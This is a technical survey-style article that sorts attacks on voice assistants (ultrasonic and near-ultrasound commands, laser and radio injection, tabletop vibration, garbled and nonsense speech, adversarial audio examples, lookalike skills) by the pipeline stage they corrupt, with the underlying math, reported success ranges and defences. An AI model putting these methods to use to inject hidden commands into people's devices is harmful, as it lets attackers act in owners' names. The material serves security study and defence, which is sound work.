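# Classifying attacks on voice assistants by the pipeline stage they corrupt

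## How a voice assistant turns sound into action, and what counts as an error at each stage

A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or one of Google's assistants, is software that takes spoken commands and acts on them. Voice assistants run on phones, smart speakers and cars, and a spoken sentence is enough to make them place a call, order goods or open a door. An attacker who gets a false command accepted can do the same things in the owner's name. The known attacks differ widely. An attacker can aim a modulated laser at the microphone, hide a command in a song, play back a recording of the owner's voice, or publish a skill (a third-party application that the assistant opens by voice) whose name sounds like that of a popular one.

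Stage-based classification sorts attacks on a voice assistant by which of four stages gives a wrong output. The microphone and its circuits convert sound, the pressure wave that reaches the device, into audio, a digital signal. The assistant converts the audio into text and also into a decision about who is speaking. It then converts the text into an intent, the action that the user apparently wants. Perception-based classification, the main alternative, sorts attacks by what a person nearby hears and understands.

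### Origin of the four stages

*A Survey on Voice Assistant Security* (Yan, Ji et al., ACM Computing Surveys, catalogued as 2022 or 2023) reviews attacks and countermeasures. According to its abstract, the survey groups attacks "by the vulnerable system components and attack methods". Co-author Xiaoyu Ji (冀晓宇) lists four such components, described as vulnerable conversions, in his slides for a Zhejiang University course, *专题1:语音安全* ("Topic 1: Speech Security"), and cites the survey beneath them. The table applies these conversions to the command "open the garage door".

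| Stage | Input | Output | Correct output for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound to audio | Pressure wave at the device | Digital signal | A faithful recording of the sentence |
| Audio to text | Digital signal | Transcript | "open the garage door" |
| Audio to identity | Digital signal | A speaker's name, or a yes or no to a claimed identity | The owner |
| Text to intent | Transcript | Intent and its details | Action: open; object: the garage door |

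### From the pressure wave to a digital signal

Suppose a homeowner says the sentence to a device in the kitchen. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a study of inaudible commands that shares three authors with the survey, describes the hardware that first picks up the voice. Most phones and wearables contain a MEMS microphone, a miniature microphone in which a thin membrane and a fixed, perforated plate form a capacitor. Air pressure bends the membrane, which changes the capacitance. Because the charge on the capacitor stays nearly constant, the voltage changes too.

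An amplifier strengthens this voltage, and a low-pass filter removes frequencies above the range of human hearing, about 20 kHz. An analogue-to-digital converter then measures the voltage at regular intervals, typically 44,100 times a second, and rounds each measurement to a number. A signal sampled this way can represent only frequencies below half the sampling rate, or roughly 22 kHz. The filter and converter are both meant to ensure that the audio contains only what a person in the room could have heard. This stage makes an error when its output contains anything else.

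Until someone says the wake word, the phrase that makes the assistant start processing speech, the software checks incoming audio only for that phrase. Ji's list has no separate entry for this step. It fits best as a small case of audio to text, because it decides which words are in the audio. Ji treats it that way too, and the slides' examples of attacks on speech recognition include speech with altered timing that triggers an Amazon Echo's wake word. On some devices, the step also checks who is speaking. In the products that Zhang and colleagues described in 2017, an Echo accepted "Alexa" from anyone with a clear and loud voice, while Siri accepted "Hey Siri" only from the person who had trained it.

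### Two outputs from one signal

The recognition software does not work on the raw numbers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, set out the usual preparation. The software suppresses noise, drops silent stretches, cuts the rest into short overlapping frames and computes the frequency spectrum of each frame. It then rescales the spectrum to match human hearing, which separates low tones more finely than high ones. The common formula for this mel scale is

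mel = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f / 700),

where f is the frequency in hertz. A tone of 1,000 Hz sits at about 1,000 mel and a tone of 2,000 Hz at only about 1,520. From the rescaled spectrum the software derives a handful of features per frame, often 12 or 13 numbers, which Ji describes as the most common features for recognising words and speakers alike. All this happens after the signal has become digital, so a fault here belongs to the recognition stages and not to sound to audio. Chen and colleagues, who cut the pipeline more finely, give the preparation a module of its own.

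Speech recognition, which converts audio into a written transcript, traditionally takes two further steps. An acoustic model estimates which speech sounds or letters the features represent. A language model then assembles these into words, using the probability of different word sequences to distinguish words that sound alike. For the owner's command, it has to rank "garage door" above "garbage door".

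Speaker recognition uses the voice in the same audio to decide who is talking. In identification the software picks one person out of several enrolled speakers; in verification it accepts or rejects one claimed identity. A classical verification system works with a ratio of two likelihoods:

score = p(Y | H₀) / p(Y | H₁).

Y is the recording, H₀ is the hypothesis that the claimed person spoke it, and H₁ is the hypothesis that somebody else did. The system computes the likelihood of Y under H₀ from a model of that person's voice, and under H₁ from a background model of many voices. It accepts the claim if the score reaches a set threshold, regardless of who or what produced the voice.

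The assistant produces the transcript and this speaker score independently. A diagram in the 2025 edition of Ji's slides shows audio from a microphone going to two models, one for the content and one for the speaker. An error in the audio therefore reaches both models, but an error in one branch doesn't necessarily affect the other, so an assistant can transcribe a recording perfectly and still identify the wrong speaker.

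Real products do not always match the diagram. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*, a 2023 survey, treats speech recognition and speaker recognition as the two major functions of these applications, though some have only one. It sorts attacks by function so that users can see which threats concern them. Where both functions exist, they may cover different words. In 2017, Siri checked the speaker's identity on the wake phrase, and the command that followed typically went to a recogniser that ignored who was speaking. In such cases, "the same audio" means the same recording, but the identity comes from its first second and the text from the rest.

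### From text to intent, and on to the action

Language understanding converts the transcript into an intent and its details. *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (2021) separates two tasks. Intent detection establishes what the user wants, and slot filling labels the words that give the details. *FPI* (Khaziev, Shahid and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Amazon's Alexa group on tracing errors, describes the sequence in a large commercial assistant. When a user asks to open the garage door, one classifier assigns the request to a topic, the control of household devices, and a second assigns the intent, to open something. A third component finds the named object and matches it to a known one, so that "the garage door" becomes the particular motor registered to the user's house.

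Many requests go to a skill rather than a built-in function. For these, the intent classifier gives its label a confidence score, and the assistant matches the label to one of the available skills and opens it. Choosing the wrong skill is an error in the text-to-intent stage, even if that skill works exactly as its developer wrote it.

In the last stage, execution, the assistant sends the instruction to the door and reports back with a synthetic voice or a light. Errors can also occur in these two steps, although neither is one of the four conversions. Khaziev and colleagues keep a separate category for wrong actions that follow correct processing. The boundaries between stages also depend on the assistant being built from separate parts. Audio-language models lack these parts because a single model goes straight from audio to a reply or an action.

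### Finding the stage at fault

Errors are common even without an attacker. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026), which covers requests that an assistant cannot complete and answers with a stock reply, reports that a large fraction of interactions with deployed assistants fail early in the pipeline. Accidental activation, misrecognised speech and requests for unsupported functions all contribute. Whether or not an attacker is responsible, one early mistake produces a string of odd results, and somebody has to work out which component caused them.

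In a study by Khaziev and colleagues, human annotators marked about 11.5 million user requests in eight languages as correct or assigned them to a type of error. They attributed each failure to the first component that failed. In one example, a user says "open the garage door", the transcript reads "open the garbage door", and the assistant replies that it cannot find a door called "garbage". The search for the door failed because it received the wrong name, so the fault lies with speech recognition. In a second example, the transcript omits only the word "the" and the door still opens. The annotators would record a recognition error, but not as the cause of a failure.

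This practice suggests a working rule for attacks: *an attack belongs to the first stage whose output is wrong for the input it received*. The rule adapts Khaziev and colleagues' convention for accidents and does not come from Yan and colleagues. An output is wrong if it differs from what the stage should produce for that input, so a stage that correctly processes a corrupted input is not at fault. Khaziev and colleagues' pipeline is a single line without speaker recognition, but the four-stage version forks, so the rule needs one addition. If the audio is right and both the transcript and the identity are wrong, neither error comes first, and the attack belongs to both stages.

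DolphinAttack corrupts the stage that converts sound to audio. The attacker transmits a command on an ultrasonic carrier, which nobody in the room can hear. Imperfections in the microphone and amplifier shift part of the signal down to ordinary speech frequencies before the filter can remove it. The resulting audio contains the inaudible command as ordinary speech, which the recogniser transcribes correctly.

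For the audio-to-text stage, Ji's slides cite an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner on the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. Carlini and Wagner added a barely noticeable disturbance to a recording of someone saying it was time for class, and DeepSpeech transcribed it as "open the door". The digital signal was accurate, so the first error was in the transcript. An input like this, altered by calculation so that a model produces the wrong output while people notice little or no change, is called an adversarial example.

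If an attacker plays a recording of the owner saying "open the garage door", the audio and the transcript are accurate. The assistant's only error is identifying the live speaker as the owner, so this is an attack on the step from audio to identity.

Ji describes a malicious skill that exploits users' politeness at the text-to-intent stage. Its developer registers a longer, more polite form of a common command. Language understanding tends to select the skill with the longer matching phrase, so a user who says "please" may open the wrong skill even though every word of the transcript is correct.

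The rule does not always agree with Ji's slides, which also place under intent the malicious skills whose names sound like those of legitimate ones. In the slides' example, a request for "rat game" opens "rap game". If the transcript already reads "rap game", language understanding worked correctly and the first error is in audio to text. However, the attacker did not change the recogniser and only added a skill to the catalogue. Sorting attacks by erroneous output can therefore give a different answer from sorting them by what the attacker changed.

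Applying the rule also requires knowing what each stage should have done and what it did. In the replay example, "the owner" is a correct answer to the owner's recorded voice if speaker recognition only has to match a voice to a name, but it is an error if the stage has to establish who is speaking now, as security requires. Khaziev and colleagues acknowledge that the point of failure can be ambiguous unless one corrects each component and runs the request again. When they compared single annotators' labels with those from a more careful process involving several annotators and an expert, the single annotators averaged 57.4% on F1, a measure that combines how many of the flagged errors are real with how many of the real errors get flagged. They did best on speech recognition, at 61.5%, and worse within language understanding, at 44% for topics and intents and 34% for named objects. A researcher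 who stages an attack has an easier task, since she knows what she sent and can often read the transcript.

### Describing the attacker

The stage an attack corrupts is a poor guide to how hard the attack is to carry out. To assess difficulty, researchers specify the attacker's aim, knowledge and means of delivery. An untargeted attack succeeds if it turns "lock" into any other word, while a targeted attack has to produce the word the attacker chose, such as "open". Targeted attacks are harder, and an attacker needs one to issue a command.

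A white-box attacker knows everything about the model under attack, a grey-box attacker knows only some of its components, and a black-box attacker has access only to its inputs and outputs. Within a single attack, the attacker may know some stages better than others. Zhang and colleagues assumed an adversary who never touches the victim's device but has bought and studied a device of the same model. She therefore knows its microphone well, however much or little she knows about its recognition software.

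An attacker can deliver a recording by file or over the air. With file input, the attacker gives a digital recording directly to the recognition software, as a customer of an online transcription service does. Over the air, a loudspeaker plays the recording and the device's microphone picks it up. Chen and colleagues list what happens on the way: the signal weakens with distance, reflections from walls and furniture overlap with it, and background noise mixes in. The loudspeaker and microphone add their own distortions. These changes may ruin a carefully computed disturbance, so an attack that succeeds with a file may not work over the air. File input also bypasses the microphone, so it cannot test an attack on the sound-to-audio stage.

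## Sound to audio: attacks on the microphone

An attacker targets the first stage by sending the device a signal other than audible speech, such as ultrasound, laser light or a radio wave, that makes the microphone's output contain a spoken command. This is a transduction attack, which makes a sensor output a signal that was not present in the form the sensor was built to measure.

### How ultrasound turns into speech

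An ideal microphone is linear. Doubling the air pressure doubles the voltage, and a tone at one frequency produces a voltage at that frequency only. Such a microphone would pass ultrasound on as ultrasound, and the low-pass filter would remove it. Real membranes and amplifiers deviate slightly from this ideal. Zhang and colleagues describe the deviation with a single extra term:

output = Av + Bv²,

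where v is the incoming signal, A is the ordinary gain and B is the gain of the squared part. The true response also has cubic and higher terms, but Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, ignore them as extremely weak.

The attacker uses the spoken command, m(t), to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone called the carrier. AM radio stations do the same with radio waves. The transmitted signal is

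v = (1 + m(t)) cos(ωt),

where ω is the carrier's angular frequency. All the energy in v lies close to the carrier frequency, above the range of hearing. Inside the microphone, squaring gives

v² = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)² cos(2ωt).

The second part lies around twice the carrier frequency. The low-pass filter removes it, along with the linear term Av, and leaves

B(½ + m + ½m²).

The ½ is a constant voltage, which the circuit blocks. The m is the command, back at its original audible frequencies, and the ½m² is distortion.

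Take a 400 Hz tone as the "command" and a carrier of 30 kHz. The transmitted sound has three components, at 29,600, 30,000 and 30,400 Hz, all of them inaudible. Squaring creates new tones at the differences between these frequencies. Neighbouring components differ by 400 Hz and the outer two by 800 Hz. With m = cos(2π·400t), the filtered output is

B(¾ + cos(2π·400t) + ¼cos(2π·800t)).

The audio therefore contains the 400 Hz tone and an 800 Hz tone, a quarter as strong, that was not in the command. When Zhang and colleagues ran this test on a Nexus 7 tablet, they found the 800 Hz tone and others at 1,200 Hz and above. Squaring alone cannot produce 1,200 Hz from this input, so the formula only approximates a real device. At some carrier frequencies the unwanted tones were stronger than the 400 Hz tone, and commands sent on those carriers failed.

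Speech consists of many tones at once, and the distortion might have made it unrecognisable. To check, Zhang and colleagues compared recordings of the word "Hey" with the synthetic original, using a measure of how much their speech features differed. An ordinary recording of the word played aloud scored 3.1. The version recovered from ultrasound scored 7.6, just under their limit of 8 for recognisable speech.

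The squared term also explains why these attacks need intense ultrasound. If the pressure at the device falls by half, the recovered command falls to a quarter of its strength, and it soon becomes too weak to distinguish from background noise.

Researchers disagree about which component does the squaring. Zhang and colleagues measured the signal at the output of two types of microphone and found that the microphone had already recovered the audible tone. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, attribute the squaring to the amplifier. The classification is the same either way, since both components belong to the sound-to-audio stage.

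### Attacks through the air

DolphinAttack, the 2017 study by Zhang and colleagues, tested 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems. The team counted a command as accepted only if every word was transcribed correctly, and nearly all the devices accepted at least one. The greatest distance at which a command worked was 175 cm for an iPhone 4s, 165 cm for an Amazon Echo, 10 cm for an Audi's built-in system and 4 cm for an iPhone 6s. Both iPhones ran Siri, and two units of the iPhone SE gave similar results, which suggests that most of the variation comes from the audio hardware.

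The success rate of an attack on the first stage, the microphone, can still depend partly on the second, the recogniser. On one iPhone SE, Siri accepted commands from 30 cm away, but voice search in Google's Chrome browser accepted them only from 16 cm. Background noise also affects success. With an Apple Watch 20 cm from the source, the command "turn on airplane mode" worked in every trial in office noise, 80% in café noise and 30% in street noise. The shorter wake phrase still worked in 90% of trials in street noise.

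More power should extend the range, but loudspeakers, like microphones, are non-linear, so at high power the attacker's loudspeaker converts part of the ultrasound into speech that people nearby can hear. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), which has the same main title as Roy and colleagues' study, reached 10 feet (3 m), but Roy and colleagues report that the attack became partially audible. This leakage also affects the classification, because a microphone makes no error when it records a command that the loudspeaker has already emitted as ordinary sound.

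Roy and colleagues got around the problem by dividing the signal between loudspeakers. If one plays the bare carrier and another the modulated command, neither can produce the original command, m, by squaring its own signal. The two signals meet only at the microphone, which squares their sum and recovers the command. The second loudspeaker still leaks m², a garbled but audible noise, so the team cut the command into narrow frequency bands and gave each band its own small loudspeaker. Squaring a narrow band yields mostly very low frequencies, which people hear poorly. The team then optimised the boundaries between bands to keep the combined leakage as far below the threshold of hearing as possible.

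This arrangement controlled an Amazon Echo, an iPhone and Samsung devices from 25 feet (7.6 m), a range limited by the amplifier's power. The attack worked from outside a house with open windows but failed when the doors and windows were closed, because glass and walls weaken ultrasound too much. It remained unclear whether a stronger amplifier would overcome this, and whether such intense ultrasound would become audible inside the human ear.

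### Attacks through a tabletop

Ultrasound also travels through solids, and phones often lie on tables. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) sent commands through the tabletop from a small vibrating disc fixed underneath. The attack worked on 15 of 17 phone models. On an aluminium strip 30 feet (9.1 m) long, the longest they could buy, a Google Pixel at the far end accepted every command. (The first author is not the Yan whose survey the four stages come from.)

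To find out how the signal reached the microphone, the team blocked a phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape. Airborne ultrasound then failed, but the attack through the table still worked, so the vibration must have entered through the phone's body. The attack failed on the Huawei Mate 9 and the Samsung Galaxy Note 10+, which both have curved backs, and this also suggests that the body matters. The team installed the same operating system on the Samsung and on a phone they had successfully attacked, and the attack still failed on the Samsung. They concluded that the structure and material of its body were the likely reason.

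How much energy crosses from table to phone depends on how well the two materials match. The fraction transmitted is

T = 4Z₁Z₂ / (Z₁ + Z₂)²,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the acoustic impedances of the table and the phone, a property that depends on density and the speed of sound. T equals 1 when the impedances are the same and falls as they diverge. For a glass phone, Yan and colleagues calculated values of 0.97 to 0.99 on aluminium but only 0.31 to 0.46 on fibreboard. Their measurements agree: the attack reached the full length of the metal and glass tables, about half a metre on fibreboard, and no distance at all on plastic. A tablecloth with a non-woven backing stopped it completely, though a plain polyester one hardly mattered. It could not reach the microphones of an Amazon Echo or a Google Home.

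The setting also let the attacker receive answers. An initial command turned the phone's volume down, and a hidden microphone under the table recorded the assistant's quiet replies. In a demonstration, the assistant read out a passcode that had arrived by text message. Five volunteers who were not looking at their screens noticed nothing.

Vibrations of different frequencies travel through a tabletop at different speeds, a drawback that air does not have. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an approximation in which speed rises with the square root of frequency, so a 40 kHz component travels about 41% faster than one at 20 kHz. Over a long table, the parts of a command arrive at different times, which distorts the speech. Yan and colleagues limited the effect through their choice of signal. Liu and colleagues correct for it in advance, after estimating the phone's position from the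 sound it makes when the owner puts it down. Their commands also imitate the owner's voice, so the attack involves a second stage of the pipeline.

The most recent measurement described here covers only activation by the wake phrase, with a median success rate above 89.8% on six smartphones. That figure probably overstates how often a complete attack would succeed, because wake phrases did at least as well as longer commands in the earlier noise tests. The older studies tested only devices on sale by 2021, and because results depend strongly on hardware, the distances they report are a poor guide to newer phones.

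### Attacks from an ordinary loudspeaker

The need for special transmitters has hindered attackers. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) notes that ultrasound attacks typically depend on specialised hardware, whereas commodity loudspeakers can reproduce frequencies just below ultrasound. NUIT, Xia and colleagues' attack, uses frequencies from 16 to 22 kHz, which most adults cannot hear. The signal can come from a website, an app or a video that the victim plays. The victim's own loudspeaker then delivers it to a microphone, so the attacker can be anywhere.

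The range is only 6 kHz wide, and this creates a difficulty. Speech with a bandwidth of 6 kHz takes up 12 kHz after ordinary amplitude modulation, because the process places one copy above the carrier and a mirror image below it. Xia and colleagues transmit only one of the two copies, a technique called single-sideband modulation. After squaring and filtering, what remains of the signal, apart from a constant, is proportional to

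m + ½(m² + m̂²),

where m̂ is the command with every component shifted by a quarter of a cycle. For the 400 Hz tone, m² + m̂² is cos² + sin², which always equals 1. The 800 Hz distortion disappears. In speech the components also interact with each other, so some distortion remains.

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2017 that carriers below 20 kHz would not work, because the microphone's filter would let the carrier through and the recording would differ from the intended speech. NUIT showed that this is not a serious problem, because recognisers ignore frequencies that high. The microphone correctly records the near-ultrasound that was in the room, and only the low-frequency copy, which the assistant acts on, is erroneous. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that some young people can hear the near-ultrasound, so the attack is not inaudible to everyone, but the stage at fault is the same.

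Xia and colleagues tested 17 devices and found that one form of the attack, in which a device's loudspeaker targets its own microphone, worked on ten. The main constraint was time, because assistants mute or lower their loudspeakers soon after the wake word, in as little as 0.77 seconds, and the whole command has to fit into that interval. "Open the door" fits if spoken quickly. A request to text a friend for money fitted in English, Chinese and French but was too long in Spanish. On most devices, the assistant's spoken reply could still alert the owner. The attacker could silence the reply without silencing the attack on only three iPhone models, which control the two volumes separately.

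In the other form, one device attacks another nearby, and this worked on 16 of the 17. The maximum distance at which at least 80% of attempts succeeded ranged from 1 cm to 4.6 m, depending on the strength of the loudspeaker and on the target. Attacks played from phones generally had a range of less than 10 cm, while those played from a television worked across a room. MP3 compression discards much of the sound above 16 kHz, and attacks stored in that format failed against Siri. They still worked against the assistants from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whose wake words need less bandwidth.

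### Light, radio waves and magnetic fields

A microphone can also produce a speech signal when no pressure wave has reached it. In Light Commands, the best-known example, an attacker points a laser at the microphone and varies the beam's brightness to match the waveform of a spoken command. The membrane and the air around it warm and cool as the brightness changes, which causes movement like that caused by sound. Light that falls on the microphone's semiconductor chip can also release electric charge, which adds a voltage directly to the signal.

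Other attacks bypass the membrane. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2015 attack by Kasmi and Esteves on phones with headphones plugged in. The headphone cable acts as an antenna and picks up a radio signal modulated with a command. The phone's audio circuit cannot distinguish the resulting voltage from one produced by the headset's microphone. A 2016 follow-up sent the interference by wire, through the power supply of a charging phone. Wireless chargers offer a related route because their magnetic field can induce a voltage in circuits near the coil.

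CapSpeaker, from 2021, makes capacitors in nearby electronics vibrate and emit ultrasound. It therefore deceives the target device in the same way as DolphinAttack, and is not one of these electrical attacks. The distances in the table come from Liu and colleagues and Xia and colleagues, who compare their own attacks with earlier ones.

| Route | What reaches the device | Where the false signal arises | Reported range |
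|---|---|---|---|
| Laser (Light Commands) | Light of varying brightness | Membrane and microphone chip | 110 m |
| Radio interference (2015) | Radio wave | Headphone cable and audio circuit | 1.2 m |
| Power supply (2016) | Interference along a wire | Circuits connected to the supply | Length of the cable |
| Wireless charger | Magnetic field | Circuits near the charging coil | 5 cm |
| CapSpeaker (2021) | Ultrasound from capacitors | Microphone and amplifier | 10.5 cm |

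The laser has by far the longest range, but it needs a clear line of sight to the microphone and, according to Liu and colleagues, costly equipment. The charger attack needs neither line of sight nor a loudspeaker, but the phone must lie almost on top of the coil. All five attacks belong to the same stage under the working rule because in each, the device produces audio of speech that nobody in the room could have heard.

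### Changing the hardware

The microphone's low-pass filter acts too late to stop an ultrasonic command, but a filter in front of the amplifier would help. *MetaGuardian* (2025) points out that such a filter is hard to add, whether manufacturers alter commercial microphones or users attach external filters. If Zhang and colleagues are right that the effect begins at the membrane, an early filter also cannot undo the squaring that happens there.

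Another idea is to build microphones that stay linear. In DolphinAttack, the iPhone 6 Plus rejected inaudible commands and responded to an inaudible wake phrase only from 2 cm away. Zhang and colleagues presented the phone as an example for other manufacturers. To find out why it resists, Xia and colleagues later played an 18 kHz tone at increasing volume. The phone's response stayed linear up to 115 dB, while an iPhone X's became non-linear at 73 dB. The older phone's low-gain amplifier rarely gets near its limits.

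The low gain also makes normal commands harder to recognise. When commands were played at the level of a soft voice, the iPhone 6 Plus recognised only half of them from 10 cm and none from 20 cm or farther, while the iPhone X and XR recognised all of them from 50 cm. Xia and colleagues therefore advise against low gain as a defence, and suspect that Apple moved to higher-gain amplifiers because of poor usability.

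Zhang and colleagues also proposed a circuit that detects modulated ultrasound before the filter, works out what command it would produce and subtracts that command from the signal. Roy and colleagues consider the problem easy to solve with new hardware, since an additional ultrasonic microphone would reveal the attack. Both measures require added hardware, so they do not protect existing devices.

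Each attack route needs its own protection. An opaque barrier over the sound opening blocks a laser, but it must leave a way for sound to get around it. A shielded cable picks up less radio interference. Yan and colleagues suggest laying the phone on soft woven fabric to protect against attacks through a table. A filter that removes ultrasound does not stop a laser attack, because light can imitate speech at audible frequencies from the start.

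### Looking for traces in the recording

A software defence has to recognise the attack from the audio alone, and it can do so by looking for traces of the ½m² term. For speech, this term contains the differences between all the frequencies in the voice, some of which fall below about 50 Hz, where a human voice has almost no energy. Roy and colleagues search this low band for faint patterns that follow the speech above it. In their tests, the detector caught 98% of attacks, and 97% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to cancel the traces, but the added signal either spoils the command or raises the energy in a band that should be nearly silent.

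Other traces have proved less dependable. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues noticed that recovered commands differed from genuine speech between 500 and 1,000 Hz. Their classifier sorted all 14 test clips correctly, but every clip was the phrase "Hey Siri" in a synthetic voice. Three years later, Yan and colleagues found no significant difference in that band when the ultrasound came through a table. They instead found unusual energy between 10 and 20 kHz, and proposed flagging recordings where this band was too strong relative to the frequencies below it. This test suited the 54 attacks they generated, but it cannot work on phones such as the Xiaomi Mi 5, whose filter removes everything above 10 kHz. A detector fitted to one route or device may therefore miss the same kind of attack on another.

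Xia and colleagues argue that a carefully shaped signal, such as their own single-sideband one, can evade the earlier software detectors. Their alternative makes use of the fact that near-ultrasound survives in the recording. The software splits the audio at 16 kHz, squares the upper part, as the microphone would, and measures how closely the result matches the lower part:

R = (1/T) ∫ s_low(t) · s_high²(t) dt,

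taken over short windows of length T. A strong match means that the apparent speech came from the high frequencies. In 300 recordings from one iPhone XR, 100 of a person and 200 of attacks, the method made no errors. The researchers ran it as a simulation, because they had no access to the assistants' software, and the person and the attacking phone were both only 5 cm away. The method also depends on the carrier. If it lies well above 20 kHz, the device's filter removes it and leaves nothing to compare.

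All these detectors check for by-products of an ultrasonic or near-ultrasonic carrier. A laser whose brightness varies directly with the command's waveform has no such carrier, so the detectors should miss it.

### Comparing microphones and jamming the attack

Devices with several microphones can also look for ultrasonic attacks by comparing the signal's strength at each microphone. Ultrasound fades faster in air than speech does, and the body of a smart speaker casts a sharper acoustic shadow at high frequencies, so an ultrasonic signal varies between microphones in a way that ordinary speech does not. The same comparison can expose a laser attack, because the narrow beam hits one microphone while the others record silence, unless the attacker illuminates several at once. Xia and colleagues note that these defences protect only devices with the extra sensors. The same limit applies to some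 forms of liveness detection, which checks that a living person is speaking.

Detection may also come too late, after the assistant has carried out the command. Liu and colleagues proposed a defence in 2025 that tries to block the command as it arrives. The phone's loudspeaker emits an ultrasonic signal that mixes with any incoming attack and makes the recovered command unintelligible to the recogniser. Because attacks can come at any time and on different carrier frequencies, the team trained the signal against attacks with random timing and frequency, while keeping normal speech recognisable. The defence blocked more than 98% of attempts in tests with three types of inaudible attack. The phone must transmit whenever its microphone is listening, and its loudspeaker must be able to produce ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues found in 2017 that the loudspeaker of a Galaxy S6 Edge weakened frequencies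 above 20 kHz, but this defence needs little power because a phone's loudspeaker is close to its microphone.

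## Audio to text: attacks on speech recognition

An attack on speech recognition succeeds when the recogniser transcribes an accurate recording as containing a command, but a listener hears only noise, nonsense, music or a different sentence. An engineer can check the recording against the pressure wave that reached the microphone, but no instrument gives the correct transcript, so researchers compare the recogniser's output with what people report hearing.

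Attackers can garble a spoken command while keeping the features the recogniser uses, invent nonsense words that resemble a command, or calculate a small change to an ordinary recording.

### Garbled speech that keeps its features

Recognition software keeps only a few features per frame, so many different sounds have nearly the same features, and an attacker can look for a sound that matches a command but that people cannot understand. In the 2016 attack Hidden Voice Commands, Nicholas Carlini and others computed the features of a spoken command, converted them back into audio and covered the result with noise. According to Chen and colleagues, Google's speech service and smartphone assistant still recognised the command.

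Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) point out in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* that the white-box version of this attack took at least 32 hours to run and worked only on an older type of statistical recogniser. The resulting audio also worked only through the loudspeaker the attackers had used to prepare it.

Abdullah and colleagues' own method takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the model. It exploits a step in which the software splits each frame into its component frequencies. For every frequency, the calculation gives a complex number a + bi, which contains both the strength of that frequency and its phase, or position in its cycle. Recognisers usually keep only the strength,

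magnitude = √(a² + b²).

The values 3 + 4i and 5 + 0i both have a magnitude of 5, so an attacker can swap one for the other without affecting features computed from magnitude. Playing a short stretch of sound backwards also preserves magnitude, so the samples 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 have the same magnitude at every frequency. If an attacker reverses many short stretches in a row, the spectrum stays much the same, but the waveform jumps at each join and people hear noise. Attackers can also speed commands up and add loud tones at frequencies that the software filters out before recognition.

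The study tested ten speech recognisers, five of them commercial services. When given audio files directly, each recogniser accepted a distorted version of every phrase the team tried on it. The team then played samples to seven of them from one foot (30 cm) away. DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser from Mozilla, transcribed all 15 of its samples correctly, and the other six transcribed 20 out of 24 correctly. One of those six, a version of the open-source recogniser Kaldi, failed on every sample at first and succeeded only with less distorted ones. The researchers suspect that its training data contained too little noise.

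The evidence about listeners is much weaker, because Abdullah and colleagues did not test any. They argue that online listening surveys leave too many factors uncontrolled, such as age, first language and audio equipment. Instead, they relied on established findings about hearing and picked the worst-sounding samples by ear. Those findings make it likely that people would struggle to understand the samples, but they do not show that a given clip is unintelligible. If a listener can also make out "open the door" in a clip, the recogniser has made no error in transcribing it that way.

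Another reason the added tones fit the audio-to-text stage badly is that a recogniser that removes high-pitched noise and transcribes the speech underneath is working as its designers intended. Its transcript is wrong only by the standard of a listener distracted by the noise.

### Nonsense words

In *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant and Missense Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (2019), Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith used clear but meaningless speech. People can tell when a word is made up, but a speech recogniser normally looks for the closest real words. When the researchers said "voo terg spron" to Google Assistant three times, it transcribed the phrase as "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom".

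To make the recogniser mistake nonsense for a command, the researchers took five three-word commands, such as "turn on light", and replaced the opening consonants to produce rhyming sounds. They discarded any that appeared in an English word list and had a speech synthesiser read out the rest. The language model, which normally corrects mistakes, can help the attacker. If the recogniser takes the first nonsense word for "turn", the model raises the probability that "on" and "light" will follow. In one test, the assistant's running transcript changed from "some months cause pain" to "what's my car's paint" and finally to the target, "what's my name".

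The researchers sent audio files to the assistant until they had three working versions of each of five commands. This took about 2,000 tests, so fewer than one in a hundred succeeded. A sixth command, "who am I", produced no working version. They also found 15 nonsense versions of the wake phrase "Hey Google" and played each one over the air with each of the 15 command versions. Four of the 225 combinations worked. The file results were repeatable, but the four successes over the air did not reliably work again.

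Seventeen native English speakers gave valid answers in a listening test of 12 successful clips. Eight heard no meaning in any clip, and nobody recognised the wake phrase. Three recognised "turn on light" in one clip, although the paper's discussion says no listener heard a command in any sound that triggered one. The test shows that such inputs exist, but it had too few listeners and clips to show how often people would notice them.

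Some successful attacks also depended on the language-understanding stage. In one, the transcript read "turns off the light", which is not an instruction, but the assistant switched the light off anyway. The attack still belongs to the audio-to-text stage because the first error was in the transcript. Misheard words also let attackers squat on the names of skills, but in that case the user speaks normally.

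### Calculating an adversarial example

An adversarial example can start from any recording. The best-known method is that of Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, whose attack on DeepSpeech supplied the earlier example of an ordinary sentence transcribed as "open the door". Given a recording x and a target transcript t, they look for a change δ that solves the problem

minimise |δ|² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ.

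The first term, |δ|², is the sum of the squared changes to the samples, and minimising it keeps the change small. The loss, ℓ, measures how far the recogniser is from producing the target transcript. The constant c sets the weight of the loss relative to the first term. The condition on the right limits loudness. In it, dBₓ(δ) is the peak level of the change relative to the peak level of the recording, in decibels, and τ is the highest level allowed. Each time the calculation finds a solution, the attacker lowers τ and repeats it, stopping when it finds no solution.

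The loss has to allow for the fact that people say the same word at different speeds. DeepSpeech divides each second into 50 frames and gives, for every frame, a probability for each letter, for a space and for a blank. To read off a word, it merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so "oo-p-een" becomes "open". Many frame sequences spell the same phrase, and the probability of the phrase is the sum of their probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

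ℓ = −log Σ P(sequence),

where the sum covers every sequence that reduces to the target.

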